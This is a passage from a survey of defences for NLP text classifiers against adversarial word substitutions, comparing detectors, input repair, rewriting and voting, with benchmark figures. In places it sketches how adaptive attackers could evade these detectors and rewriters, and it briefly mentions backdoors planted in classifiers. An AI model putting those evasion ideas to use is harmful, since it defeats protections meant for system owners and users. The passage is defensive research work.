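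Σ is hard to estimate from 768 numbers per text because many of the numbers are nearly redundant, which makes Σ⁻¹ unstable, and because a few odd training texts can distort the estimate. Yoo and colleagues therefore use kernel PCA to compress the features to 100 numbers, then estimate μ and Σ only from the subset of training texts that forms the tightest cluster. Against TextFooler on IMDB, these two steps raised the detection rate from 86.3 per cent for a plain Gaussian to 96.6 per cent, both at a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. RDE had the highest AUC among the detectors they tested in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, attack and classifier, and it needed no adversarial examples for training.

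The local outlier factor is a general statistical test that can take the place of the Gaussian. It compares how crowded the space is around a text with how crowded it is around that text's nearest neighbours:

LOF(z) = average density around the k nearest neighbours of z / density around z.

A text's score is its neighbours' density divided by its own, where density is roughly one divided by the typical distance to the neighbours. A score near 1 is normal. If a text lies three times as far from its neighbours as they lie from theirs, its score is about 3. This method works for clusters of any shape, but the defender has to store the features of many clean texts and search them for every new input.

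Both methods need values from inside the network, so a company that rents its classifier from someone else can't use them. RDE, like WDR, does poorly on very short texts. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences with a median length of 16 words, RDE caught only 66.1 per cent of the adversarial texts generated by TextFooler and 48.0 per cent of those generated by BAE.

### Words that do not fit their context

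*RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for the replaced words. It uses part of ELECTRA, which was trained in a way that happens to resemble an attack. One network replaced some of the words in ordinary text with plausible alternatives, and a second, the discriminator, learned to tell whether each word was original. Zhu and colleagues use the discriminator without further training. Their procedure has four steps.

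1. The discriminator gives each word, or fragment of a word, a probability of being a replacement.
2. RTD-Guard puts a mask in place of the five with the highest probabilities.
3. It runs the classifier on the original text and on the masked one, and computes S = (f(x)_c − f(x_masked)_c)², where c is the label of the original text.
4. It flags the text if S is greater than a threshold, by default 0.09, which corresponds to a change in confidence of 0.3.

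One of their examples is a news item about an e-mail scam aimed at a police force, which BERT classified as "science and technology" with a confidence of 0.97. The attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and the label became "world" with a confidence of 0.54. Masking the five most suspicious pieces restored "science and technology" at 0.96. Confidence in "world" therefore fell by at least 0.50, which makes S at least 0.25, well above the threshold.

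The masks don't have to cover every altered word. In a sports item with 11 replaced words, masking five restored the correct label with a confidence of 0.98.

GradMask, an earlier detector, also masks words and measures how the classifier's confidence changes. It uses the gradient of the classifier's score to choose the words that matter most to the current label, so it needs access to the network's weights. These are often the replaced words in an adversarial text, but in a clean text they carry the meaning, so masking several of them lowers the confidence and causes false alarms. Zhu and colleagues got the best results from GradMask with only one or two masks. RTD-Guard instead masks the least natural words, which in a clean text tend to be names and rare terms, so it can mask five and usually leave the meaning intact.

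### RTD-Guard against its rivals

Zhu and colleagues tested RTD-Guard on AG News, IMDB and Yelp with a BERT classifier and four attacks: TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and TF-adjusted, a version of TextFooler with a much stricter similarity minimum. The altered texts came from a benchmark that Yoo and colleagues published with RDE. The table gives detection rates on AG News at a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, and the time each detector took for 2,444 news items.

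| Detector | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TF-adjusted | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGWS | 82.4% | 91.0% | 65.0% | 64.1% | 78.3 |
| RDE | 95.8% | 89.7% | 89.6% | 92.2% | 63.9 |
| GradMask | 95.4% | 90.9% | 90.6% | 99.0% | 168.3 |
| WDR | 96.5% | 94.2% | 91.4% | 94.1% | 384.1 |
| RTD-Guard | 97.5% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 100% | 35.3 |

RTD-Guard caught between 96.3 and 98.5 per cent of adversarial inputs on IMDB, depending on the attack, and between 97.6 and 100 per cent on Yelp. It had or tied for the best detection rate in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and attack. The exception was the TF-adjusted attack on IMDB, where RDE caught 98.7 per cent and RTD-Guard 96.3 per cent.

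Some of these leads are small. RTD-Guard is one point ahead of WDR against TextFooler on AG News. If half of the 2,444 items were adversarial, the margin of error on each rate is about 0.9 points, so chance could account for most of the difference. The lead over RDE depends on which test of RDE is used. In Yoo and colleagues' own test, RDE caught 96.6 per cent of the adversarial texts BAE made from AG News, 7 points more than in the later comparison. With that figure, RTD-Guard's lead on those texts would be 1.5 points instead of 8.5. The lead over FGWS is much larger and doesn't depend on such details.

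The F1 scores in the comparison are less useful because Zhu and colleagues probably did not calculate them all at the same threshold. RTD-Guard's published F1 for TextFooler on AG News is 94.9 per cent, but its detection rate of 97.5 per cent with 10 per cent false alarms would give 94.0 per cent on a balanced set. The score for FGWS matches the 10 per cent false-alarm rate exactly.

Zhu and colleagues also left out SST-2, although the benchmark includes it. Its short sentences were the hardest texts for RDE, so how well RTD-Guard would do on short comments or messages is still unknown. The discriminator is specific to one language, and they warn that the detector may fail on multilingual text.

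RTD-Guard's speed is a clearer advantage. Running BERT once on all 2,444 items took 8.9 seconds. RTD-Guard, which runs BERT twice and the discriminator once, took 35.3 seconds, or 14 milliseconds per item. WDR took nearly 11 times as long because it runs BERT about once per word. An average AG News item has 43 words, and 43 runs at 8.9 seconds each would take 383 seconds, almost exactly what Zhu and colleagues measured. For a 215-word IMDB review, WDR would need five times as many BERT runs, while RTD-Guard would still need only two. With the smallest version of ELECTRA, RTD-Guard took 28.8 seconds and still caught 96.1 per cent of the news items altered by TextFooler.

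### When attacks are rare, most flags are wrong

All these tests use a far higher proportion of adversarial texts than most real systems are likely to receive. Suppose 10,000 texts arrive and 1 per cent are adversarial. At the rates RTD-Guard achieved against TextFooler on AG News, it would flag, on average, 97.5 of the 100 adversarial texts and 990 (10 per cent) of the 9,900 clean ones. Only about 9 per cent of these 1,087.5 flags would be correct.

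In general, if π is the share of incoming texts that are adversarial,

precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F).

With the same T and F, precision is 52 per cent when one text in ten is adversarial and 91 per cent when half are. A better detection rate adds little to precision when attacks are rare. FGWS misses 15 more of every hundred adversarial texts, but its precision would still be 7.7 per cent when one text in a hundred is adversarial.

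Reducing false alarms helps much more. If π is 1 per cent and T stays at 97.5 per cent, F has to be about 1 per cent for half of the flags to be correct. Zhu and colleagues give detection rates only at 10 per cent false alarms, but Mozes and colleagues also tested FGWS at 1 and 5 per cent. On IMDB, its detection rate then ranged from 33.6 to 90.0 per cent, depending on the attack and the setting. Even with the lowest of these rates, at 1 per cent false alarms, about a quarter of the flags would be correct, but two-thirds of the adversarial texts would get through.

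Mosca and colleagues recommend lowering the detection threshold when a missed attack would be disastrous. Lowering WDR's threshold from 0.5 to 0.15 raised its detection rate from 95.2 to 98.4 per cent, while reducing precision by less than 2 points and F1 by about 2 points in their balanced test. They consider this especially attractive if attacks are infrequent and false alarms do little harm. However, the false-alarm rate rose from 10.5 to 17.7 per cent. In the example with 10,000 texts, the change would catch three more adversarial texts and add about 710 false alarms, so each false alarm would have to do very little harm for the change to be worthwhile.

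Yoo and colleagues show in an appendix how the ratio of adversarial to clean texts affects detection. With roughly one adversarial text to nine clean ones, RDE's F1 against the TF-adjusted attack on IMDB fell from 95.0 to 73.7 per cent. On AG News, where that attack seldom succeeds and adversarial texts were rarer still, it fell from 95.4 to 47.4 per cent. AUC dropped by less than one point in both cases, so a reader who saw only AUC would miss the fall in F1.

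Whether a precision of 9 per cent is acceptable depends on what happens to flagged texts. If the system discards them, 990 innocent writers lose their messages. If a moderator checks them, he or she reads 11 texts for every adversarial one, which might be tolerable for a small forum but not for a large one. False alarms do the least harm if the system tries to repair flagged texts, because the classifier often still labels a clean text correctly after a few of its words have changed.

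### Failed attacks and attackers who know about the detector

The detection rates above come from fixed adversarial sets that contain few if any failed attacks. Yoo and colleagues discarded every altered text that did not change the label, and Zhu and colleagues used the same benchmark without describing any change to that rule. Mozes and colleagues counted only successful adversarial examples in the true positive rate. Mosca and colleagues define an adversarial example as one that changes the label but don't say how they handled failed attempts.

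When Yoo and colleagues put the failed attempts back, RDE's AUC hardly changed for TextFooler and PWWS, which mostly succeed, but fell sharply for BAE and TF-adjusted. A failed attack doesn't cause an error, but detecting it could still be useful, because an attacker who searches by querying the classifier submits many unsuccessful versions before finding one that works. A detector that recognised those versions could stop the search early, though the published detection rates don't show whether any of these detectors can do so.

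A second gap concerns what the attacker knows. Greedy attacks stop as soon as the label flips, which leaves the text close to the boundary between two labels, where a small change can push it back. Yoo and colleagues tested an attacker who knows this and continues until the classifier is more than 90 per cent confident in the wrong label. With RoBERTa on IMDB, this stronger version of TextFooler lowered RDE's AUC from 98.6 to 92.9 per cent, while the average number of queries rose only from 625 to 786. FGWS's AUC rose slightly, probably because the longer attack replaced more words. Fine-tuning the classifier on 80 adversarial examples that the defender had already caught raised RDE's AUC back to 94.5 per cent. An attacker with full access to the network could evade RDE completely, but the texts had more grammatical errors and strayed further from the original meaning.

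Zhu and colleagues did not test RTD-Guard against an attacker who knows about it, even though it also relies on adversarial texts lying close to the decision boundary. ELECTRA is public, so such an attacker could run its discriminator and choose only replacements that it rates as natural. This would leave fewer words to choose from and might make many attacks fail. Mozes and colleagues similarly found that attacks became substantially weaker when they allowed only replacements as frequent as the original words, a restriction that would defeat FGWS.

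Mosca and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work. Shen and colleagues claim that *TextDefense* withstands these attacks, lowering their success rate and forcing attackers to change more words. Wang and colleagues ran attacks both on the classifier alone and on the classifier and detector together. They report that their detector, which compares the classifier's label for the original text with a vote over randomly altered copies, did better than DISP and FGWS in both settings.

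## Repairing the input before it is classified

A repair program changes the suspicious parts of a text and passes the result to the classifier, whereas a detector only flags the text and leaves someone to decide what to do with it. Some repair programs correct only spelling, some replace suspect words, and others rewrite the whole text. More extensive repairs can undo more kinds of attack, but they also create more chances of damaging unaltered text.

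### Spelling correction

A spelling corrector replaces words it does not recognise with the words the writer probably intended. It learns from ordinary text and needs no adversarial examples. Alshemali and Kalita (2019), in *Toward Mitigating Adversarial Texts*, choose each correction by how common the candidate is and how well it fits the surrounding words. They tested their corrector on Yelp reviews that several attacks had already altered. Accuracy rose by an average of 26.6 per cent with positive and negative labels, and by 16.3 per cent with ratings from one to five stars.

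In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) correct misspellings with a neural network that receives a word's first letter, its last letter and the letters in between without their order. "Artsit" and "Artist" therefore give it the same input. They trained it on words with random typos and placed it before a BERT classifier for film-review sentences. An attacker who could change a single character cut BERT's accuracy from 90.3 to 45.8 per cent, and the corrector raised it to 75 per cent. The corrector that recognised the most words did not always protect the classifier best. An attacker can try many misspellings of a word, so a corrector that turns them into several different wrong words gives the attacker more options than one that always makes the same mistake.

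Zhou and colleagues compared a spelling checker with DISP, their program that finds altered words and estimates replacements from the context. The table gives BERT's accuracy on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, after each kind of edit alone.

| Edit | BERT alone | Spelling checker | DISP | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 91.7% | 92.3% | 92.0% |
| Letter inserted | 65.0% | 90.8% | 82.8% | 91.3% |
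| Letter deleted | 65.4% | 81.9% | 82.8% | 86.8% |
| Letters swapped | 67.7% | 88.4% | 83.0% | 90.6% |
| Random word substituted | 53.9% | 59.9% | 77.7% | 77.8% |
| Similar word substituted | 65.6% | 70.0% | 77.8% | 78.5% |

The checker beat DISP on inserted and swapped letters but did little against substituted words, which are spelled correctly. It also did worse on long texts. On IMDB reviews it caught 94 per cent of the words with an inserted letter, but only 4 per cent of the words it changed had been altered by the attack. If each review had one altered word, the checker must have changed about 22 words per review, and the other 21 or so were presumably names, slang and ordinary typos. Accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews fell from 94.3 to 91.9 per cent, a larger loss than on the short sentences.

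### One code for several words

A spelling corrector has to infer which word the writer meant. *Robust Encodings*, by Jones and colleagues (2020), avoids this step by assigning a single code to all the words that share likely misspellings. The program replaces each input word with its code, and the classifier receives only the codes. A typo that leaves the code unchanged can't affect the label.

Groups of similarly spelled words overlap, so giving similar words the same code can merge words with different meanings. "Best" is one letter away from "beast", "beast" from "boast", and "boast" from "boost". If every such pair must share a code, all four words do, and the classifier can no longer distinguish "the best film" from "the boost film". Jones and colleagues therefore also tried splitting large groups, which preserves more meaning but lets some typos change the code.

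Each text has few possible encodings, so the researchers could check every typo their rules allowed instead of relying on an attack to find the most damaging ones. With BERT, accuracy averaged 71.3 per cent across six language tasks under the worst allowed typos. A typo corrector from earlier work reached only 35.3 per cent, even against a simple greedy attack. The attacks could misspell every word in a text, which probably explains why the corrector did so much worse than in Pruthi's test with one changed character.

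*Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (2021) applies the same idea to words with similar meanings. Its Synonym Encoding Method (SEM) groups words that lie close together in a table of word vectors and replaces every member of a group with one word. If "delights", "joys" and "pleasures" all become "joys", an attacker gains nothing by exchanging them. SEM needs a table of synonyms but no adversarial examples. The owner must retrain the classifier on encoded text, so SEM cannot simply be placed in front of an existing classifier.

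Larger groups block more substitutions, but they also remove distinctions that the classifier needs. Suppose a word-count classifier has weights of 1.2 for "great", 0.8 for "good", 0.2 for "fine", −0.5 for "passable" and −1.4 for "mediocre". If SEM groups only "great" with "good", their shared weight might be about 1.0, which is close to both original weights. If it allows larger distances between synonyms, the group may grow word by word until all five share one code. If the words are equally common, their shared weight would be roughly the average, 0.06. An attacker could then no longer change the score by swapping these words, but the classifier would also give "a great film" and "a mediocre film" the same score.

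*TextShield* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which is by a different team from *TextDefense*, gives the best figures for comparing SEM with other repairs. SEM lowered BERT's clean accuracy from 92.3 to 89.5 per cent on IMDB reviews but only from 94.6 to 94.1 on AG News. This fits the example above, since the difference between "great" and "passable" matters for sentiment but hardly ever for the topic of a news item.

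On 1,000 IMDB reviews altered in advance by TextFooler, SEM raised accuracy from 28.0 to 85.5 per cent. This kind of test overstates the robustness of any method that retrains the classifier. Si and colleagues found that retraining without a defence restored the correct labels for most of a saved set of altered texts, but gave no protection against a new attack. Much of SEM's gain could therefore come from retraining alone.

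### DISP: guessing a word from its neighbours

DISP leaves most of the text alone and tries to repair only the altered words. It works in three steps.

1. The discriminator, a BERT network with a small output layer, decides for each word or word fragment whether someone has altered it.
2. For each flagged word, the estimator takes two neighbours on either side and a mask in the middle. A second BERT network turns this window into 768 numbers, T, and a matrix W converts them into a vector of 300 numbers, e = TW, which is an estimate of the original word's vector.
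3. A search finds the word whose vector is nearest to e and puts it into the text. The search uses a graph of neighbouring words, so its running time grows with the logarithm of the vocabulary's size.

Training needs no labels for the texts and no access to the classifier. Zhou and colleagues randomly changed letters and words in the training texts so that the discriminator could learn to detect changed words. The estimator learned from ordinary text by minimising the squared distance between its estimate e and the true word's vector.

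The replacement doesn't have to be the original word. When DISP changed a misspelling of "original" to "imaginative", the review kept its correct label. DISP fails when the surrounding words give too little information. In "My reaction in a word: disapponitment", the estimator replaced the misspelling with "that", which removed the only sign that the review was negative. In a sentence with three misspelled words, it changed "funtny" to "silly" instead of "funny", and the classifier labelled a positive review negative. A spelling checker might well have handled both cases, which is why the combination did best in the table above.

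Averaged over the five kinds of edit, DISP raised accuracy on SST-2 from 63.5 to 80.8 per cent, still 11.5 points below clean accuracy. To find out which step was responsible for the gap, Zhou and colleagues gave DISP the correct original for every word it flagged, and accuracy rose to 84.3 per cent. Poor replacements therefore accounted for about 3.5 points of the gap, and the discriminator's mistakes for the other 8.

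DISP's reported leads over its best single rival, 2.51 per cent on SST-2 and 5.10 per cent on IMDB, are relative increases. In percentage points, the leads are 2.0 and 4.5.

Zhou and colleagues tested DISP on adversarial examples prepared in advance, not against a live attack. For each test text, they generated 50 altered versions and picked one that changed the prediction or, if none did, the one classified with the lowest confidence. This attack is weak on long reviews, where BERT still scored 85.7 per cent without a defence. DISP raised that to 93.1 per cent and lowered accuracy on clean text by only 0.5 points.

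On IMDB, when the attack replaced words with similar ones, DISP's discriminator caught only 21 per cent of the altered words, and four out of five of its flags were wrong. Accuracy still rose from 86.2 to 93.5 per cent, recovering 90 per cent of the accuracy lost to the attack. If both results come from the same reviews, correct repairs can't explain most of this gain. More likely, BERT misclassified the selected reviews by only a small margin, and changing almost any few words was enough to restore the correct label.

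DISP transferred well between two sets of film reviews. A version trained on IMDB scored 80.1 per cent on altered SST-2 sentences, within a point of the version trained on SST-2. Zhou and colleagues also tested DISP on a task where the classifier judges whether a sentence is linguistically acceptable. One edit per sentence cut BERT's accuracy from 85.2 to 12.1 per cent, and DISP restored it to 55.0. But a misspelling or a random word often makes a sentence unacceptable, so many of the answers counted as BERT's errors were probably correct.

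### TextShield: correcting the words that matter most

TextShield first decides whether the whole text is adversarial and then repairs it only if the answer is yes. Both stages use saliency, a measure of how strongly a word influences the classifier's output. In its simplest form, the saliency of word i for label j is

r_ij = ∂F_j(X) / ∂w_i,

where F_j(X) is the classifier's confidence in label j and w_i is the word's vector. Attacks tend to change influential words, so an adversarial text should have an unusual pattern of saliency. TextShield computes saliency in four ways and gives each list of values to a small network that reads it in order. A final layer combines the four results into a single decision.

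If the detector flags the text, the corrector treats a word as suspect when

R > β × (R_max − R_min) + R_min,

where R is the word's saliency and R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest values in the text. Shen and colleagues got the best results with β = 0.4. If the values in a text ranged from 0.05 to 0.85, the corrector would suspect every word above 0.37. It replaces each suspect with its most frequent synonym from WordNet, and the classifier labels the result. (Their appendix describes a β of 1 as treating every word as suspect, but by the formula it would treat none that way.)

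The detector needs 2,000 successful adversarial texts for each label and as many clean ones. Shen and colleagues left the attack used in each main test out of the training data to imitate an unfamiliar attack. TextShield doesn't change the classifier's weights, but it needs access to them to compute saliency.

Repairing the input raised BERT's accuracy on texts altered in advance by TextFooler from 45.5 to 89.5 per cent on AG News, from 28.0 to 86.5 on IMDB and from 10.0 to 64.5 on Yahoo Answers questions. Accuracy on unaltered texts fell by 0.6, 4.0 and 1.7 points respectively. SEM came within one point on AG News and IMDB, at 88.5 and 85.5 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance on 1,000 texts.

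The detector accounts for part of TextShield's advantage over other repairs. Shen and colleagues attached the same corrector to two older detectors: FGWS, which looks for rare words, and WDR, which deletes words one at a time. On the same AG News texts, these combinations scored 80.0 and 83.5 per cent. Accuracy fell by 7 to 11 points, depending on the attack, when the corrector replaced rare words instead of influential ones.

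TextShield was less successful against BERT-Attack, which takes its replacements from a language model rather than a list of synonyms. On AG News, it raised accuracy from 9.6 to only 63.0 per cent, even though its detector had been trained on examples from that attack. It recovered about 90 per cent of the accuracy lost to TextFooler, but only 63 per cent of that lost to BERT-Attack. The corrector may be the weak point, because replacing the attacker's word with a synonym is useful only if the attacker's word was itself a synonym of the original.

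### EDIT: searching for a different label

Sabir, Babar and Abuadbba (2023), in *Interpretability and Transparency-Driven Detection and Transformation of Textual Adversarial Examples (IT-DT)*, describe a system that passes a text to a human when it cannot repair it. The later version, EDIT, was published as Alert-ME. Its detector summarises how the classifier distributes its attention over the words, how sensitive the output is to that attention and how common the words are. A set of decision trees then labels the text clean or adversarial. Sabir and colleagues trained the detector on 1,000 clean texts and 1,000 adversarial ones from three attacks. It missed 3.6 to 13.6 per cent of adversarial texts and wrongly flagged 0.6 to 5 per cent of clean ones, depending on the dataset and classifier.

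A separate program looks for the altered words in a flagged text, using six kinds of evidence that include rarity, grammatical errors and whether deleting the word changes the label. EDIT then takes the suspects in order and collects up to ten replacements each from WordNet, a table of word vectors and BERT. It chooses the replacement with the highest total of four scores:

score = fall in confidence in the current label + similarity of the two texts + similarity of the two words + frequency of the new word.

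The search ends when the detector accepts the text as clean and the classifier gives it a different label. If that never happens, EDIT sends an alert to a security analyst, with a record of what it tried. A spelling corrector checks the text before the classifier gives the final label.

This search is almost the greedy substitution attack in reverse. If there are two possible labels and the attack has succeeded, any flip gives the correct answer. When the detector flags a clean text by mistake, the same search looks for substitutions that turn a correct label into a wrong one. The low false-alarm rate limits the damage, as do the cases in which the search fails and a human takes over.

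The first version reported that median accuracy on adversarial examples rose from zero to 93.0 per cent over four datasets. This figure measures accuracy restored on attacks that had already succeeded, not accuracy under a live attack. The later version defines two overall scores. One counts the texts that end up with the correct label, and the other also counts wrongly labelled texts for which EDIT raised an alert. If EDIT repaired 150 of 200 adversarial texts and raised alerts for 30 of the rest, the scores would be 75 and 90 per cent. The second score is reasonable for a company with analysts ready to read the alerts, but a system that sent every text to a human would score 100 per cent on it.

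### How errors combine in two stages

A system that detects and then repairs can fail at either stage. Suppose that every text in a fixed adversarial set fools the classifier, that the detector flags 90 per cent of them, and that the repair restores the correct label for 80 per cent of those flagged. The system recovers

0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72,

or 72 per cent of the texts. Of the remaining 28 per cent, 10 never reached the repair stage and 18 went through it without success. A perfect detector would raise the total to 80 per cent, while a perfect repair would raise it to 90, so in this example work on the repair would pay more.

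Mistakes on clean text also pass through both stages. Suppose that the detector flags 10 per cent of clean texts and that repairing them turns 15 per cent of the flagged ones from right to wrong. Clean accuracy then falls by 0.10 × 0.15, or 1.5 percentage points. Whether the system helps depends on how common attacks are:

| Adversarial texts per 10,000 | Errors prevented | Clean texts flagged | New errors on clean texts | Net change in errors |
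|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72 | 990 | about 149 | about 77 more |
| 500 | 360 | 950 | about 143 | about 217 fewer |
| 1,000 | 720 | 900 | 135 | 585 fewer |

The break-even share is 0.015 / (0.015 + 0.72), or about 2 per cent.

The figure of 15 per cent is invented, and the real one probably varies a lot with the task. Shen and colleagues publish F1 scores and detection rates for TextShield. If their tests used equal numbers of clean and adversarial texts, these results imply that the detector raised false alarms on 5 to 11 per cent of clean AG News items and 5 to 9 per cent of clean IMDB reviews. Clean accuracy fell by 0.6 points on news and 4.0 on reviews. So at most about one in nine false alarms became an error on news, compared with about four to eight in ten on reviews. The estimate is rough because it combines separate tests, but a higher rate on reviews makes sense. Replacing the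 most influential words of a film review can easily change its sentiment, while a sports report usually contains many other words about sport.

The 72 per cent also applies only to texts made in advance. A live attacker who fails with one version can submit another. If each version had an independent 28 per cent chance of getting through, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.72⁵, or 81 per cent, after five attempts and 96 per cent after ten. Real versions of the same text resemble each other, so their chances are not independent and the attacker would need more attempts to reach these probabilities.

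### ATINTER: learning to undo an attack

A rewriter can repair a text without first identifying which words are suspect. ATINTER, the system in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, rewrites the whole text and passes the new version to the unchanged classifier. ATINTER uses a version of T5, a language model that converts one text into another, with 220 million adjustable weights.

The training data come from TextFooler attacks on the whole training set of the task. If an attack turns the text x into x̂₁, then x̂₂, and finally x̂ₖ, the rewriter T learns

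T(x̂ᵢ) = x for every step i, and T(x) = x.

The second rule trains the rewriter to leave clean text unchanged. The intermediate steps matter because each one makes the text slightly more misleading. A greedy attacker also submits these intermediate texts during a live attack and uses the changes in the classifier's confidence to guide the search. A rewriter that undoes the steps hides those changes from the attacker.

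The tests used five live attacks with no limit on queries. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* reports 100 minus the attack success rate. Multiplying this by clean accuracy gives the accuracy under attack shown in the table.

| Attack | SST-2: BERT alone | SST-2: with ATINTER | AG News: BERT alone | AG News: with ATINTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 92.0% | 94.9% | 94.7% |
| TextFooler | 4.4% | 22.1% | 17.3% | 69.1% |
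| PWWS | 12.4% | 21.1% | 41.0% | 60.5% |
| TextBugger | 28.9% | 37.3% | 45.3% | 60.5% |
| DeepWordBug | 17.2% | 23.3% | 36.9% | 47.1% |
| BAE | 31.3% | 31.5% | 80.5% | 82.7% |

Accuracy on clean text fell only slightly. ATINTER helped most against TextFooler, the attack it was trained on, and hardly at all against BAE. The paper suggests this is because BAE takes its replacement words from BERT, whereas TextFooler takes them from a table of word vectors. DeepWordBug, which changes only letters, still caused errors on more than half of the news items, so running a spelling corrector before ATINTER might help.

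ATINTER failed to stop most attacks on SST-2, where the texts in this test averaged only 9.4 words. When an attacker replaces the one or two words that carry the sentiment, the rest of the sentence may not contain enough information for any program to recover the originals.

TextShield's accuracy of 89.5 per cent on AG News and ATINTER's 69.1 per cent are not directly comparable, although both were measured with BERT against TextFooler. ATINTER faced a stronger attack, which cut undefended BERT's accuracy to 17.3 per cent, compared with 45.5 per cent in TextShield's test. The attacker in ATINTER's test could also try again, while TextShield was tested on texts made in advance. TextShield might do much worse under ATINTER's conditions.

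ATINTER also made attacks on AG News slower, raising the average number of queries TextFooler needed per item from 334 to 520. However, ATINTER takes 95 milliseconds to process each text, compared with 22 for SHIELD, a defence that retrains part of the classifier.

### From film reviews to news

A separate rewriter is especially useful if it can protect classifiers that weren't used in its training. The version trained on attacks against BERT with SST-2 sentences protected three other networks on the same task about as well as it protected BERT. With RoBERTa, for example, the share of TextFooler attacks that failed rose from 5.0 to 25.1 per cent, compared with 4.8 to 24.0 per cent for BERT.

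Moving the rewriter to another task was harder. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* placed the same SST-2 rewriter, without further training, before a BERT classifier for AG News. In one example, TextFooler had changed "bushmeat trade" to "bushmeat barter" in a headline about the spread of a virus, and the rewriter restored "trade". Over the whole test, 100 minus the attack's success rate rose from 18.2 to 30.8 per cent, while clean accuracy fell from 94.2 to 93.1 per cent. Accuracy under attack therefore rose from about 17 to 29 per cent.

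So the rewriter had learned something about TextFooler's substitutions that does not depend on films or sentiment. But the version trained on AG News reached 73.0 per cent on the paper's scale, so the transferred version achieved only about 23 per cent of the possible gain. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the transferred version reached only 2.8 per cent, up from 1.1.

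Transfer worked best on a smaller set of film reviews, where the version trained on SST-2 reached 29.3 per cent and one trained on the smaller set itself reached 21.1. The paper attributes this to the amount of training data, since SST-2 has about 67,000 texts and the smaller set has 10,000. The rewriter also improved by more than 2.5 points when it was first trained, without any attacks, to restore 100,000 Wikipedia sentences with 15 per cent of their words replaced at random.

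### Rewriting with large language models

Larger rewriters did much better. On SST-2, the share of attack attempts that failed, averaged over the five attacks, rose from 21.9 per cent with a rewriter of 60 million weights to 29.4 with 220 million, 37.8 with 770 million and 45.9 with 3 billion. Clean accuracy stayed between 92.0 and 92.4 per cent. The largest rewriter is about 27 times the size of the BERT classifier it protects.

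General-purpose language models are larger still and can follow written instructions, so a defender may not need to train a rewriter. *Adversarial Text Purification* (2024) prompts such a model to rewrite an adversarial text so that its meaning stays similar and the classifier labels it correctly. It reports an average improvement of more than 65 per cent in accuracy under attack. The method repairs existing adversarial examples, so this figure is closer to restored accuracy than to ATINTER's results under live attack.

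*Reformulation is All You Need* (2025) rewrites inputs to protect against both adversarial examples and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a classifier during training. Both attacks depend on details of wording that a human reader would ignore, and rewriting may remove those details without changing the meaning. The paper reports better results than earlier defences that work on the input.

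However, a paraphrase can preserve the meaning of the altered text without undoing the attack. If an attacker has changed "funny" to "laughable", a faithful paraphrase might say "ridiculous", and the review would still look negative. ATINTER avoids this problem in principle because it learns to restore the original text, but it needs thousands of pairs of altered and original texts to learn from. A model that works from an instruction has to infer from the rest of the review that "laughable" was probably not the writer's word. It may also change a clean text that is unusual, such as a sarcastic review.

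A rewriter is a neural network that an attacker can also try to fool. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* argues that this would be difficult because the attacker sees the classifier's scores but never the rewriter's, and because a small change to the input tends to change the rewritten text either not at all or a lot. The paper does not test this argument. An attacker who knows which model the defender uses could run a copy and look for substitutions that pass through it unchanged.

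## Voting over randomly altered copies of the text

A voting defence runs the unchanged classifier on many randomly altered copies of the text and relies on it to label most of them correctly. Unlike a repair program, it doesn't have to work out what the writer originally wrote.

1. Make k copies of the incoming text.
2. In each copy, choose some words at random and drop them, mask them or replace them.
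3. Classify every copy.
4. Return the label that most copies received, or add up the confidence scores and return the label with the highest total.

Published versions differ mainly in the second step. *Using Random Perturbations to Mitigate Adversarial Attacks on Sentiment Analysis Models* (2022) splits a review into sentences and copies each sentence several times. It then picks words at random and, also at random, spell-checks each one, replaces it with a synonym or deletes it. *VoteTRANS*, by Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues, uses altered copies only for detection, comparing their labels with that of the original text. In the fourth step, a majority vote hides the confidence scores that most attacks rely on, so Li and colleagues recommend adding up the scores when the aim is to show that a defence works.

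### The chance that a copy contains no changed words

Suppose a text has n words, the attacker has changed m of them, and each copy keeps s words chosen at random. The first word kept is an unchanged one with probability (n − m)/n. If it is, the second is unchanged with probability (n − m − 1)/(n − 1), and so on. Multiplying the s fractions gives

h = C(n − m, s) / C(n, s),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For a 44-word text, about the length of an AG News item, the chance depends strongly on how many words each copy keeps:

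| Words changed | Copy keeps 4 words | Copy keeps 13 words |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 49% |
| 4 | 67% | 23% |
| 5 | 61% | 16% |
| 6 | 54% | 10% |
| 10 | 34% | 2% |

When each copy keeps four words, more than half of the copies contain none of the attacker's changes if the attacker has changed six words or fewer. With seven changed words, the share drops to 49 per cent.

A clean copy can still get the wrong label, since four words from a news item may not reveal its topic, and a copy with a changed word in it can still get the right one. If a is the accuracy on clean copies and b the accuracy on the others, a random copy is right with probability

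q = h × a + (1 − h) × b.

If a is 0.9 and b is 0.3 (invented values), and four words are kept, q is 0.67 with five changed words. With ten, q falls to 0.50, which makes the vote a coin toss.

More copies make the result of the vote more predictable but do not change q, the chance that the classifier labels a single copy correctly. If q is 0.6, the majority is right 73 per cent of the time with 9 copies, 85 per cent with 25 and 97 per cent with 100. If q is 0.4, extra copies make a wrong result more likely. Voting therefore fails when the attacker has changed many words, which can push q below 0.5. Some voting defences, such as RanMASK and SAFER, use calculations of this kind in proofs of robustness.

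### Sample Shielding

In *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest*, Rusert and Srinivasan (2022) introduced Sample Shielding, a defence based on the observation that attacks change as little of a text as they can. It makes 100 copies of the text, each containing a random 30 per cent of the words or of the sentences. The classifier labels every copy, and a majority vote decides the final label. The method doesn't need retraining, a synonym list or access to the classifier's internals.

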